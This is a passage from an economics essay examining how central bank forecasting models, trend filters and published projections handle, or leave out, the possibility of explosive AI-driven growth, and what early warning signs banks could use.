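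But better statistics would not have solved the problem. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that the largest revisions to perceived productivity trends come from growth in later years, not from corrections to old data. Calculations by Edge and colleagues suggest the same. With fully revised data, their filter would have given 1.8 percent in 1999 instead of 1.4, but would not have reached 2.5 percent until 2004.

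A higher gain speeds up the response but produces false alarms. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate in the example would reach 3.6 percent after three years. But in 1997, when the boom was already under way, that gain would have cut the estimate of trend productivity growth to 0.8 percent. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella report more success with a model that allows both long-run growth and the size of business cycles to change. They say it detects shifts in long-run growth in a "timely and reliable manner". Their main finding was a slowdown in American growth, which is much easier to detect than an explosion.

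During Covid-19, the data stopped fitting the filter. In the second quarter of 2020, the surprise in American output was nine to ten times the usual threshold for an outlier. The New York Fed suspended publication of its neutral-rate estimates for about two years, according to Liberty Street Economics (2025), the bank's research blog. Holston and colleagues then changed the model to allow for bigger temporary shocks in 2020, 2021 and 2022. This lowered the gain, so data from those years had less effect on the estimated trend.

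Treating lockdowns as outliers was sensible because people expected them to end. If economists treated a sudden AI boom the same way, they would give the least weight to the best evidence that the trend had changed. Holston and colleagues expect the filter to pick up a lasting change eventually, but that could be too late if growth doubles every few years.

### Solving the model

The estimated trend then goes into a model of the whole economy. Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive spending, prices and employment from the choices of households and firms.

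Economists usually solve these models around a balanced growth path. They divide output, capital and consumption by the level of technology, so that each becomes constant when the economy grows steadily. These constant values are the steady state. They then approximate the economy's responses to shocks with straight lines, which works well near the steady state.

Each growth rate has its own steady state. In a simplified version of the model that Edge and colleagues use,

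capital / annual output = α / (r + δ)

where α is capital's share of income, r is the real interest rate and δ is depreciation. With their values of 36 percent for α and 10 percent for δ, the capital stock is worth 2.6 years of output when growth is 2 percent a year. Faster growth raises the interest rate, so firms want less capital for each unit of output. The ratio is 2.1 years at 5 percent growth and about ten months at 30 percent.

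If growth rises once, from 2 to 5 percent, the economy moves from the first of these steady states to the second. If growth keeps rising, the steady state moves every year and the economy never reaches it. This is a serious problem for models in which people look ahead, because a household's spending this year depends on what it expects next year, which depends on the year after, and so on. To solve such a model, economists need an end point to work backwards from, normally the balanced growth path. Accelerating growth provides no such end point, and if output becomes infinite on some date, the path has nothing after that date.

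Central banks' documentation shows how much their models rely on a stable path. In *Introducing ECB BASE*, Angelini, Bokan and colleagues (2019) report that the ECB's model converges to a balanced growth path in the long run, and they present this as evidence that the model works properly. They are right for ordinary forecasting, because a model that diverged after a small shock would be useless.

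The model that the St. Louis Fed used to study AI optimism measures output growth and inflation relative to their steady-state values. It takes productivity growth as given, so it cannot show how AI might cause a boom.

The Fed's main model, FRB/US, is more flexible. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) explain in *The FRB/US Model* that, unlike many DSGE models, it does not rely on linear approximations around a steady state. It still assumes steady growth in places. Households and firms in the model adjust their spending gradually towards a desired level, so in a growing economy they would always lag behind it without a correction. *PAC Basics* (2014), a technical note on FRB/US, describes a correction, equal to potential growth multiplied by a fixed factor, that removes the lag in a "balanced growth equilibrium". It works at 2 percent growth and in principle at 20 percent, but only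 if growth is constant.

A bigger limitation is that FRB/US lacks the feedback loops that cause explosive growth in theory. In the version that Brayton and colleagues describe, potential output depends on labour, capital, energy and a productivity trend. Labour depends on population, workforce participation and the length of the working week, so AI cannot add to it. Higher output also does not fund research that raises productivity. Staff could enter an accelerating productivity trend by hand and the model would produce a forecast, but the acceleration would be their assumption, and the model's other equations would be applied to an economy unlike any in the data used to estimate them.

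A single rise in the growth rate is much easier to handle. Edge and colleagues solved their model with nonlinear methods because they worried that a linear approximation would be inaccurate when the steady state changed. The solution took 20 seconds on a desktop computer from the early 2000s. The linear approximation turned out to be reasonably close, except for hours worked. They also cite 2001 work by Flint Brayton and David Reifschneider, who used the Fed's large model to study a change in long-run productivity growth. Central banks have therefore been able to model a permanent jump in growth for more than twenty years.

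A model's results depend heavily on what people in it know about the jump in growth. Edge and colleagues find that when households and firms recognise the rise immediately, interest rates rise and investment and employment fall sharply. When they learn about it gradually, jobs and investment go through a long boom, as in the late 1990s. Kuang notes in *Long Run Growth Uncertainty* that existing business-cycle models generally ignore uncertainty about long-run growth. An explosive scenario would need an explicit assumption about what people expect, because nobody in it would have seen anything similar before.

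Models built for narrower purposes can go wrong even at modest growth rates. The Federal Reserve's *Macroeconomic Model Guide* (2025) describes the model behind its bank stress tests, in which

output growth = potential growth − 1.4 × yearly rise in the unemployment rate

If potential growth is 2 percent and unemployment rises by four percentage points in a year, output in the model falls by 3.6 percent. That reasonably describes a recession, which is what the Fed designed the model for. But in the displacement scenario that Warsh described, unemployment rises because machines do the work, and output grows faster than usual. With the same rise in unemployment, staff would have to enter potential growth of 7.6 percent just to get 2 percent output growth.

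### Three years ahead

Most official forecasts end long before the Dallas Fed's chart does. The Bank of England's main forecast covers three years, and the Fed's stress scenarios cover thirteen quarters. The "longer run" column of the Fed's projections goes further, but it records a steady growth rate, which an accelerating economy doesn't have.

The first three years of an explosive path can look like ordinary growth. In the slow case from the growth models, output after three years is only 0.1 percent higher than under constant 2 percent growth. After 25 years, roughly the span from now to the end of the Dallas Fed's chart, it is 8 percent higher.

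Nobody could detect a difference of 0.1 percent, because errors in the data are far larger. *Potential output in Canada* (Chernoff, Houle and colleagues, 2026), an annual assessment by Bank of Canada staff, found that Canadian output at the end of 2025 was 3.2 percent higher than the previous assessment had projected. Much of that difference came from statisticians revising their figures for earlier years.

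The short horizon suits decisions about interest rates, but not estimates of the neutral rate, which depends on what people expect to happen much later. It also leaves out explosive growth only if that growth builds slowly or starts far in the future. A three-year forecast would cover a takeoff in 2027, so the short horizon can't be the only reason current forecasts don't include explosive growth.

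### The most likely figure

Suppose staff believe growth over the next decade has a 95 percent chance of being 2 percent a year and a 5 percent chance of being 20 percent a year. They can summarise this belief in several ways.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely growth rate | 2% |
| Median growth rate | 2% |
| Average growth rate | 2.9% |
| Growth rate that produces the average level of output after ten years | 3.9% |

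At 2 percent growth, output would be 1.22 times its starting size after ten years. At 20 percent, it would be 6.19 times as large. The average is

0.95 × 1.22 + 0.05 × 6.19 = 1.47

which is about a fifth higher than the 2 percent path. The median would be the same if the chance of explosive growth were zero, or if the explosive rate were 200 percent. The short horizon hides even more of the tail, because after three years the average level of output is only 3 percent above the 2 percent path.

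The Fed's headline projection is the median of the values that participants consider most likely. Each submission therefore leaves out unlikely outcomes such as explosive growth, and taking the median limits the effect of any extreme submissions. If nine of 19 participants submitted growth of 20 percent, the median would still be no higher than the highest figure submitted by the other ten.

However, an average would be a poor guide for setting interest rates. Under the saving formula with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1.5, the real neutral rate is 4 percent if growth is 2 percent and 31 percent if growth is 20 percent. The weighted average is 5.35 percent, which is too high in the likely case and far too low in the explosive one. A central bank would do better to publish the unlikely case separately and include its probability if the bank has an estimate.

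Uncertainty bands around a forecast could show extreme outcomes such as explosive growth, but not if they are based on past errors, as the Fed's are. Brayton and colleagues ran the Fed's FRB/US model 1,000 times with shocks drawn at random from the model's historical errors. In the third year, growth was between −0.2 and 5.7 percent in 90 percent of the runs. A method that reuses past shocks is very unlikely to produce a year of 20 percent growth, because the sample contains no shock that large.

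The Bank of England has traditionally used a fan chart, in which shaded bands around the central forecast show the range of likely outcomes. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, defends the chart because it can show that the risks are greater on one side of the forecast. Taylor admits that the Bank had no good tool to use alongside it for discussing extreme events.

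In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios for an energy shock without a central forecast, something it had last done at the start of the pandemic. The most severe scenario put energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the range implied by option prices. The Bank was therefore willing to include an unlikely case in its main report, but it could take the probability from a market. There is no comparable market for explosive growth, and bond yields are too ambiguous to fill the gap.

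Taylor still thinks a central bank needs a central forecast, because every scenario departs from one, either in its starting assumptions or in its model. Higher energy prices mainly change the assumptions. Explosive growth would require a different model, which takes more work and leaves fewer results to compare with the baseline.

### What staff let in

Staff do not have to accept the output of a filter or model. The late 1990s are the best-documented example, because *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow and Ironside, 2005) studied 30 versions of FRB/US that the Fed saved between 1996 and 2003. In the early versions, productivity and labour followed trend lines that staff had fixed in advance. The model's forecasts of growth over the following year were too low four times in a row.

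| Forecast made in | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| July 1997 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| August 1998 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| August 1999 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| August 2000 | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Inflation had not risen to match, so staff raised their estimate of the economy's capacity. They rewrote the model so that surprises in output would change its productivity path. In the July 1996 version, potential output in the business sector grew by about 2 percent a year. By January 2001, estimates of that growth exceeded 5 percent for some dates.

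Staff therefore used judgement to make a large change within a few years, without waiting for a new theory. But the August 2000 forecast was too high by 3.7 percentage points, the largest miss in the table, and staff cut their estimates of potential growth again after the 2001 recession. Forecasters who remember this have reason to be careful about raising growth assumptions during an investment boom.

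In *AI is knocking*, a May 2026 speech, Bank of Canada external deputy governor Michelle Alexopoulos said that the Bank was incorporating "limited gains" from AI into its projections and its estimates of potential output. A year earlier, its staff had treated AI only as a risk that might make growth faster than expected. They moved AI into the main assessment after surveys showed that more firms and workers were using it.

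Chernoff and colleagues show exactly how large the gains are. They adapt a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies four fractions:

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks that AI could affect | 0.29 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 0.45 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 |
| Share of income going to labour exposed to AI | 0.57 |
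| Product: gain in productivity over ten years | 0.02 |

The product is 2 percent over ten years, or 0.2 percentage points a year, which Chernoff and colleagues call conservative. In their optimistic case, they raise the profitable share to 0.6 and the cost saving to 0.4, which adds another 0.2 points a year. In their pessimistic case, workers who lose their jobs to AI struggle to find new ones, and potential growth falls by 0.1 points. After adding the risks from immigration and American tariffs, they expect Canadian potential growth to be between 1.3 and 2.3 percent in 2029.

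This formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever numbers are entered. If AI could do all the affected tasks profitably and at no cost, so that the second and third fractions were both 1, productivity would rise by 16.5 percent over ten years, or about 1.5 percent a year. If all four fractions were 1, productivity would double in ten years, or grow by only about 7 percent a year. The formula measures how much cheaper AI makes existing work. It leaves out new inventions and machines that build more machines, the two ways growth could explode in theory.

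Alexopoulos said that if AI proves to be a general-purpose technology, it would bring a large structural change and the Bank "would have to adapt accordingly". This means revising the forecast as evidence arrives, as the Fed did in the 1990s. That approach would be too slow if growth became explosive.

### Technical obstacles and choices

Economists could remove most of the technical obstacles. They could replace the normal distribution in the filter with one that allows rare, large jumps in the trend, but would still need several years of data to distinguish a jump from a temporary run of high growth. They could solve a forward-looking model by assuming that growth accelerates to 20 percent by 2035 and then stays there, which supplies the missing end point. They could also add a research sector, so that higher output leads to better technology. The BIS has already built a small model in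 which growth keeps accelerating, and staff could run a similar one alongside the main forecast instead of rebuilding FRB/US.

The other obstacles are choices about what to publish. A central bank could show one path to 2050 next to its three-year forecast. The Fed could ask each participant for the chance that growth will exceed 5 percent in any of the next ten years, which the median projection does not show. The Bank of Canada's staff could add a case that does not use the four fractions. None of this would require a central bank to change its main forecast or its interest rate.

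Staff could also enter 10 percent growth by hand, whatever estimate the filter or model produced. Their decision not to do so reflects a judgement about how likely such growth is and whether a central bank should plan for it.

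## Why central banks give the extreme paths little weight

Central banks have seldom explained why they leave explosive growth out of their forecasts. Wynne and Derr gave the most direct reason when they found "little empirical evidence" for either extreme line on the Dallas Fed's chart. Other officials have warned that acting early on AI's promise could cause inflation, and have said they will respond once the data change. But they were discussing ordinary changes in productivity growth, and not all of their arguments apply to growth of 20 percent a year. Central banks may also fear that publishing such a forecast would damage their credibility, though this is an inference from their behaviour and officials have not said so.

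### The steady record and the evidence of 2026

American output per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, a period that included the spread of electricity, the car and the computer. Anyone who expects AI to change that trend needs strong evidence, which official statistics do not yet provide.

Productivity growth has picked up. Paulson said in March that it had averaged 2.6 percent a year over the previous couple of years, and Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* gives 2.4 percent a year over three years. Both rates are well above the 1.5 percent of the 2010s, but neither is unusual over a longer period. Productivity grew by around 3 percent a year from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, and again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, according to *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*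 (Williams, 2026). Williams is president of the New York Fed and helped develop the filters that economists use to estimate trend growth.

The improvement had also weakened by early 2026. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, spoke at the same Reykjavik conference on the same day in May. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026) reported that productivity growth had slowed to 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. His staff used a statistical method for detecting switches between periods of fast and slow growth, and estimated a 25 percent chance that the economy was in a high-growth period. "I believe we should base monetary policy decisions on evidence stronger than that," Musalem said.

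AI may not have caused much of the improvement in productivity. Axios points out that the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI, and Carollo and colleagues also think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They find that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Economists at the Fed's November conference similarly told Warsh that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). At Musalem's bank, 77 percent of the staff use an approved AI tool, but that figure does not measure how much more work they get done. Mary Daly, the San Francisco Fed president, told Axios that companies "say they haven't seen the productivity yet".

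Weak productivity figures would also appear at the start of a successful transformation. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models firms that have to retrain workers and reorganise before a new technology pays off. Measured productivity falls at first, because the firms divert resources from making goods, and then rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Poor figures therefore do not refute the optimists, but a theory that predicts poor figures now and good ones at some unspecified date is of little use to a forecaster.

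Better evidence for the extreme paths comes from research, though output statistics miss much of it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, about one in eleven of those it attempted.

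GDP could look normal while AI was taking over research, because a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP and a company that uses its own AI for research does not have to sell that work. The record since 1870 is a weak guide to what would happen next, because people did the research throughout. It is still somewhat useful as a warning about bottlenecks, since faster computers did not make the whole economy grow faster. 26 percent is also far from the complete automation of software research that Davidson and colleagues assume in their simulation, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

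Forecasters disagree about how long that will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, sooner than he had thought earlier in the year. In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. According to Axios, economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected notable productivity gains from AI to take another two years in most industries, longer than they had expected in January.

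This disagreement is a good reason to keep explosive growth out of a central forecast, but it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero, because that would require more confidence about AI than the experts have.

### How early a take-off would appear in output data

Williams describes a "recognition problem", in which changes in trend productivity look obvious years later but are very hard to see as they happen. Productivity growth over a year has ranged from about −2 to 7 percent and averaged just over 2 percent. Economists can therefore infer little about the trend from a single good year, and statisticians may later revise the figure.

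Korinek's division between an AI economy and a human economy can show how much warning GDP would give. Suppose, as before, that the AI economy starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the human economy grows by 2 percent a year. If total hours worked stay constant, productivity grows as fast as output.

| Year | Growth of total output | AI's share of output at the end of the year |
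|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 23% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 36% |

Growth stays within its historical range for the first three years, leaves it in the fourth, and passes 20 percent, the lower threshold for explosive growth, in the sixth. Officials who watched only output would have about two years between the first unmistakable figure and explosive growth, less the time needed to collect and check the data. If the AI economy quadrupled every year instead, growth would be 5 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third, and officials would have one year.

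So output data could reveal a take-off before growth became explosive, but only once it was well under way. By the fourth year in the table, the AI economy has already grown sixteenfold.

Forecasters might take even longer to accept that trend growth had risen. Williams shows that a simple filter closely matches how professional forecasters have revised their views of trend productivity over the past 35 years. Economists built the filter more than twenty years ago, so the later years test it on data it was not fitted to. With a gain of 0.1, the filter's estimate of trend growth would be only 3.2 percent after the fourth year in the table and 6.4 percent after the sixth.

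Williams argues that slow recognition of changes in trend growth "is not due to a failure of imagination", because noisy data justify small revisions. He is right about changes of the size he studies, between about 1.5 and 3 percent growth. In the example, though, the filter is slow partly because it uses only economy-wide figures. Anyone who looked at the AI economy separately would see it double in the first year.

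### The cost of acting too early

Musalem's warning is about interest rates. Warsh expected AI to bring inflation down, which Axios describes as a case for keeping rates low. Musalem answered that it would be "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to lower inflation.

He compares the possible mistakes. If the Fed keeps rates up and the productivity gains arrive, it can cut rates then. If it cuts early and the gains do not arrive, inflation that is already above target stays there or rises. People may then stop believing that the Fed will return it to 2 percent, and lenders will demand higher long-term interest rates. A premature cut could therefore make borrowing more expensive for the companies investing in AI.

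The mistake also grows with time. If officials believed productivity was growing by 3 percent a year when the true rate was 1.5 percent, they would overestimate what the economy could produce by about 4.5 percent after three years. They would wrongly conclude that there was room for more spending.

AI is adding to spending now. Musalem points to data centres, electricity and memory chips, and to rising share prices that make households feel richer. Fed governor Lisa Cook, quoted by Axios, said companies had announced plans to invest about $1.5 trillion in data centres.

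Supporters of lower rates reply that cheap borrowing might help firms adopt AI sooner, which would raise productivity and eventually reduce inflation. Musalem thinks this takes "a lot of faith", both in the technology and in a central bank's power to speed it up. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan provide some support for his doubts. In their model, a central bank that fights inflation aggressively dampens the initial boom in output and hours worked but barely slows adoption. They also examined loans by large American banks since 2023. Credit commitments for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. That evidence doesn't cover the businesses adopting AI, and a rate increase of several points might discourage both groups.

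Musalem makes a strong argument against cutting rates in the hope of a productivity boom. That argument doesn't justify ignoring explosive growth, because expecting such growth would not necessarily be a reason to want lower rates. Under the saving formula, faster growth raises the neutral rate, and Musalem acknowledges that a lasting rise in productivity growth may call for higher policy rates. Larry Meyer, a Fed governor, and Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, emphasised this point in the late 1990s. Williams cites February 2000 simulations in which the Board's staff found that demand would respond faster than supply.

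A central bank that acted early on a forecast of explosive growth might raise rates sharply. If the growth never came, the result would be needless unemployment, not inflation. But in Maresca's model, where the people who buy safe bonds do not share in the gains, the right safe rate would be close to zero. Officials who don't know whether to raise or lower rates have a stronger reason to wait than the danger of inflation alone would give them.

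### The late 1990s and the 1970s

The usual example of patience that worked is the late 1990s, when the Fed held rates steady and the inflation it feared never came. Paulson says Greenspan's Fed could wait because it had earned a reputation for fighting inflation under his predecessor, Paul Volcker. Businesses and investors trusted it to act if prices began to rise.

Paulson thinks the Fed has less room for patience now. When she spoke in March 2026, inflation was 2.8 percent and had been above the 2 percent target for six years. She would give more weight to the danger of overheating in these circumstances, and would be more patient if unemployment were high. Inflation had reached 3.6 percent by September, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

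Musalem agrees that Greenspan's Fed did not raise rates in response to fast growth in this period, but stresses that it did not cut them for that reason either. The policy rate stayed above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from around 3 percent towards 2, which kept the real rate above 3 percent. With inflation at 3.6 percent, the Fed would need a policy rate above 6.6 percent to reach the same real rate. Its range in November 2026 was 3.75 to 4 percent, so holding rates steady now is a much looser policy than it was under Greenspan.

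The Fed also had help in the 1990s that it lacks today. Musalem lists an improving government budget, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding trade and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. The Fed cut rates in 1998 in response to a financial crisis and began raising them again within a year. Paulson counts the lower policy rate among the benefits of patience, but Musalem's account of the 1998 cut makes that doubtful.

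In either version, the period is a precedent only for a small rise in productivity growth. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that investment in computers, software and communications equipment had added about three-quarters of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026). The Fed took several years to recognise a change of that size. The episode does not show how the Fed would cope with growth of 10 or 20 percent.

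Musalem's other precedent is the 1970s, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and the economy's potential. It blamed inflation on oil prices and other outside forces, and let inflation take hold. The Fed eventually brought inflation down under Volcker, but doing so caused a severe recession.

Musalem concludes that officials should not count on productivity they have not seen. But the 1970s also show the danger of changing an estimate too slowly. Productivity growth had been fast for 25 years before it slowed early in the decade. Williams shows that the estimates of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, fell only gradually for most of the decade and then sharply in 1979. Officials made this mistake by continuing to believe in the old trend, without having to imagine a boom. A central bank would make the same mistake if it kept forecasting 2 percent growth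 during a take-off.

### Waiting for the data to turn

Officials often say they will adjust when the evidence changes. Musalem is "prepared to adjust" his position if higher productivity growth is clearly lowering inflation, and Alexopoulos has made a similar commitment for the Bank of Canada. On this argument, they do not need to predict AI's effects as long as they can recognise them in time.

Jefferson's speech on 13 November, *New technology, old questions* (Jefferson, 2026), suggests how they might do it. He treats the path of inflation as "the more important signal" for interest rates. He expects AI to expand what the economy can produce "substantially but gradually" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). Six days later he told a conference in Brazil that AI was raising demand and inflation for now and that any relief from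 productivity lay "in the future", but he gave no timetable (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026).

An advantage of this approach is that a central bank responding to inflation does not need to know the trend or the neutral rate. If spending runs ahead of supply, inflation rises and the bank raises rates, whether or not AI is the cause. For the same reason, Williams recommends "robust" policies, which work tolerably well under many views of the economy.

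Inflation may be a poor guide to growth in the early stages. In Williams's simulations, a rise in productivity growth pushes inflation down for a long time if people recognise it slowly, but inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point if they recognise it at once. An accompanying investment boom could push inflation up. A central bank could therefore see 2 percent inflation, think its policy was sound, and not realise that the neutral rate was climbing.

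The other difficulty is speed, because Jefferson's argument depends largely on the word "gradually", which would be wrong on the extreme paths. In the fourth year of the example above, growth reaches 8.9 percent. With the usual values of ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1.5, the saving formula gives a real neutral rate of about 14 percent, up from 4 percent when growth was 2 percent. The Fed raised its policy rate by 4.25 percentage points between March and December 2022, in one of the fastest tightening campaigns in its history. At that pace, it would need about 22 months to match this rise in the neutral rate. By then, growth would have passed 20 percent and the neutral rate 30 percent.

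The Fed could raise rates by ten percentage points in one day, but homeowners and companies with variable-rate loans could not suddenly pay that much interest, and banks that held long-term bonds would suffer large losses. The financial system limits a quick response more than the committee that sets the rate does. A central bank can prepare the financial system only if it considers beforehand that it might need to raise rates so sharply.

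### Credibility, politics and silence

A central bank would have good reason to hesitate before publishing a forecast of a singularity. If investors believed it, they would sell long-term bonds and mortgage rates would jump that day. If they didn't, they might take the bank's ordinary forecasts less seriously. Several commentators mistook the Dallas Fed's two sketches for the output of a model, which supports this concern.

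An official forecast of explosive growth could also look political. In the United States, Warsh had already used AI to argue for easier money, and senators had objected to the industry ties of his task force's leaders. Critics could call the forecast an advertisement for companies trying to raise money, or an excuse for cutting rates, even though standard theory implies that explosive growth calls for higher rates.

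But keeping quiet also influences people. An investor who sees a longer-run growth projection of 2.0 percent, with no participant far above it, could reasonably conclude that the Fed has considered explosive growth and dismissed it. The projections do not show that, because the Fed asks participants only for the most likely value. Taylor warns that if a central bank does not give its view of the outlook, "others will fill the vacuum". He means the central forecast, but the same could happen with AI, where many of the loudest forecasts come from people who sell it or invest in it.

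Paulson has already acted on this concern. Private forecasters agree so closely about the long-run policy rate that she decided to explain clearly which scenarios she considers plausible. FOMC participants disagree more. Their estimates of the neutral rate, excluding the three highest and three lowest, have spanned an average of 0.7 percentage points since 2023, twice as much as before the pandemic.

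That range is wide by the Fed's standards, but it would not cover even one percentage point of extra growth under the saving formula. A set of scenarios can mislead, just as a single forecast can, if the most extreme scenario is mild. Someone who hears that a 3.5 percent nominal neutral rate represents "truly transformative" AI may assume that nothing more extreme is possible. An official could avoid this with one sentence saying that more extreme outcomes are possible and that the scenarios leave them out.

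### A report with scenarios and no forecast

The Bank of England has tried publishing scenarios alone. Its February 2026 forecast showed inflation falling to 2 percent in April and staying close to that. Then the conflict with Iran drove up energy prices, and inflation in April was 2.8 percent. Because the Bank could not know how long the disruption would last, its April report gave three scenarios and no central forecast.

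The scenarios combined two uncertainties. One was how high energy prices would go and how long they would stay there. The other was how much workers and firms would respond by raising wages and other prices, which economists call second-round effects. Scenario A had the mildest version of both, scenario B a middling version, and scenario C the most severe.

Taylor explains that readers could not tell how much of the extra inflation in scenario C came from energy and how much from wages, because both changed at once. Three energy paths and three sizes of second-round effect make nine combinations. The Bank had published three of them, and Taylor showed all nine in his June speech. One of them, which he called scenario T for "traditional", used market prices for energy and the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects. It was close to what the Bank would normally have published as its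 forecast.

Taylor thinks the larger loss was a reference point, because households, firms and investors need to know the most likely path to judge whether news is good or bad. Scenarios show neither that path nor how likely the different outcomes are. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," he said, meaning that the uncertainty exists whether or not the Bank draws it. He also cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the rate-setting committee, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast.

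The experiment had benefits too. Taylor says the public reaction was mostly positive. Investors surveyed by the Bank expected different interest rates in each scenario, broadly in line with the paths Taylor had in mind. The scenarios helped show how the Bank would behave in circumstances it did not expect.

In April, the Bank dropped its forecast because the energy shock had made the near future unclear. With AI, most economists have a fairly good idea of the most likely growth rate over the next three years, and the uncertainty is about much higher growth. A central bank would therefore do better to keep its forecast and add an AI scenario. The April report suggests changing one assumption at a time, such as how capable AI becomes or how quickly firms adopt it, and showing the resulting interest rate. The staff scenarios that Warsh described in November, which he called illustrative, did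 neither.

Taylor also recommends the ECB's practice of keeping a library of scenarios under continuous review, because it lets policymakers use one quickly when a risk materialises and avoids a last-minute scramble. The practice suits AI well. A central bank could keep an explosive-growth scenario in such a library without publishing it, which would avoid alarming investors. Staff would have to build the model, choose an end point and work out the interest rates in advance. That would save time when the scenario was needed urgently, since the Fed's staff took years to revise their model in the 1990s.

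### Probabilities and expert surveys

Taylor also suggests attaching rough probabilities to scenarios. Musalem's 25 percent chance of a high-growth period shows that Fed officials are willing to cite such numbers. If high growth means 3 percent a year and low growth 1.5 percent, as in Williams's history, the weighted average is

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.9 percent

which is about the same as the long-run trend in output per person. This calculation cannot help with explosive growth, because it allows only for the two kinds of period that America has already had. If growth rose to 20 percent, a method built on those two would report a high-growth period with near certainty and still suggest a rate of about 3 percent.

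Central banks could easily add a third case, but they would struggle to choose its probability. There are no past examples to count, market prices help little, and a probability chosen by a committee would look more precise than it was.

Expert surveys are the most promising substitute. A central bank could publish the results as other people's judgements, as the Philadelphia Fed does with its survey of professional forecasters. The survey described by Morningstar is a partial example, because it separates how capable AI will become from how that would affect growth. Most of the disagreement the Money and Banking blog found was about the effect on growth, which economists should be best placed to study.

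Surveys also have weaknesses. Experts rarely face consequences for being wrong, and Paulson's observation about interest-rate forecasts suggests that they may copy one another. The headline result is usually a median, which hides unlikely outcomes, as the Fed's projections do. A survey would be more useful here if respondents gave the probability that growth will exceed 5, 10 and 20 percent in any year before 2040, and if the published results showed the spread of answers separately for economists and AI researchers. Repeating the survey every few months would show whether the two groups' views were converging, which they did not seem to be doing in 2026.

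Bank supervisors could test for a growth explosion without assigning it a probability, just as they test for recessions they do not expect. In a typical recession, interest rates fall and long-term government bonds gain value, which protects banks that own them. But if everyone came to expect growth of 10 percent, a bond due in ten years would lose about two-thirds of its value under the saving formula, so a bank that passed a recession test might fail this one. If Maresca is right and safe rates fall, those bonds would do well, so supervisors would need to test both cases.

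### Warning signs and the AI economy

A central bank could also agree in advance on signs that would make it take the extreme paths more seriously. The early signs on Korinek's list, such as heavy investment, would give the most time to prepare, but a bubble could also produce them.

In a May 2026 working paper for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Korinek and Patrick McKelvey proposed a measure that could help tell a take-off from a bubble. They treat the AI economy almost as a separate country, with its own production and GDP, and count the chips and electricity it buys from the human economy as imports.

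The AI economy's imports may be as informative as the total. During an investment boom, the AI economy buys more from the human economy than it sells to it, and investors cover the difference, as foreign lenders do for a country with a trade deficit. If the boom is a bubble, sales never catch up and investors eventually stop paying. In a take-off driven by machines that build machines, AI and robots would begin to design and make their own chips, factories and power plants, so imports would fall relative to production. Production would keep growing quickly at the same time, a combination that investors' enthusiasm alone could not produce.

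The measure would also give earlier warning than total GDP. Suppose a central bank agreed to publish an explosive-growth scenario once the AI economy exceeded 3 percent of output and was still doubling every year. In the example above, that happens during the second year, when total growth is still below 4 percent. The bank would have about four years before growth passed 20 percent, instead of the two it would have if it relied on total GDP.

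By one rough indicator, that threshold may not be far off. The token sales that Warsh cited in August, about 0.3 percent of American output, would pass 3 percent in about fifteen months if they kept growing sixfold a year. But sales overstate AI companies' contribution to GDP, because some of the money pays for electricity and other supplies. Customers may also be buying AI with money they used to spend on other software or on staff, in which case total output would rise by much less than AI sales. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead a central bank to publish a scenario and test the banks it supervises, but not to change its interest rate.
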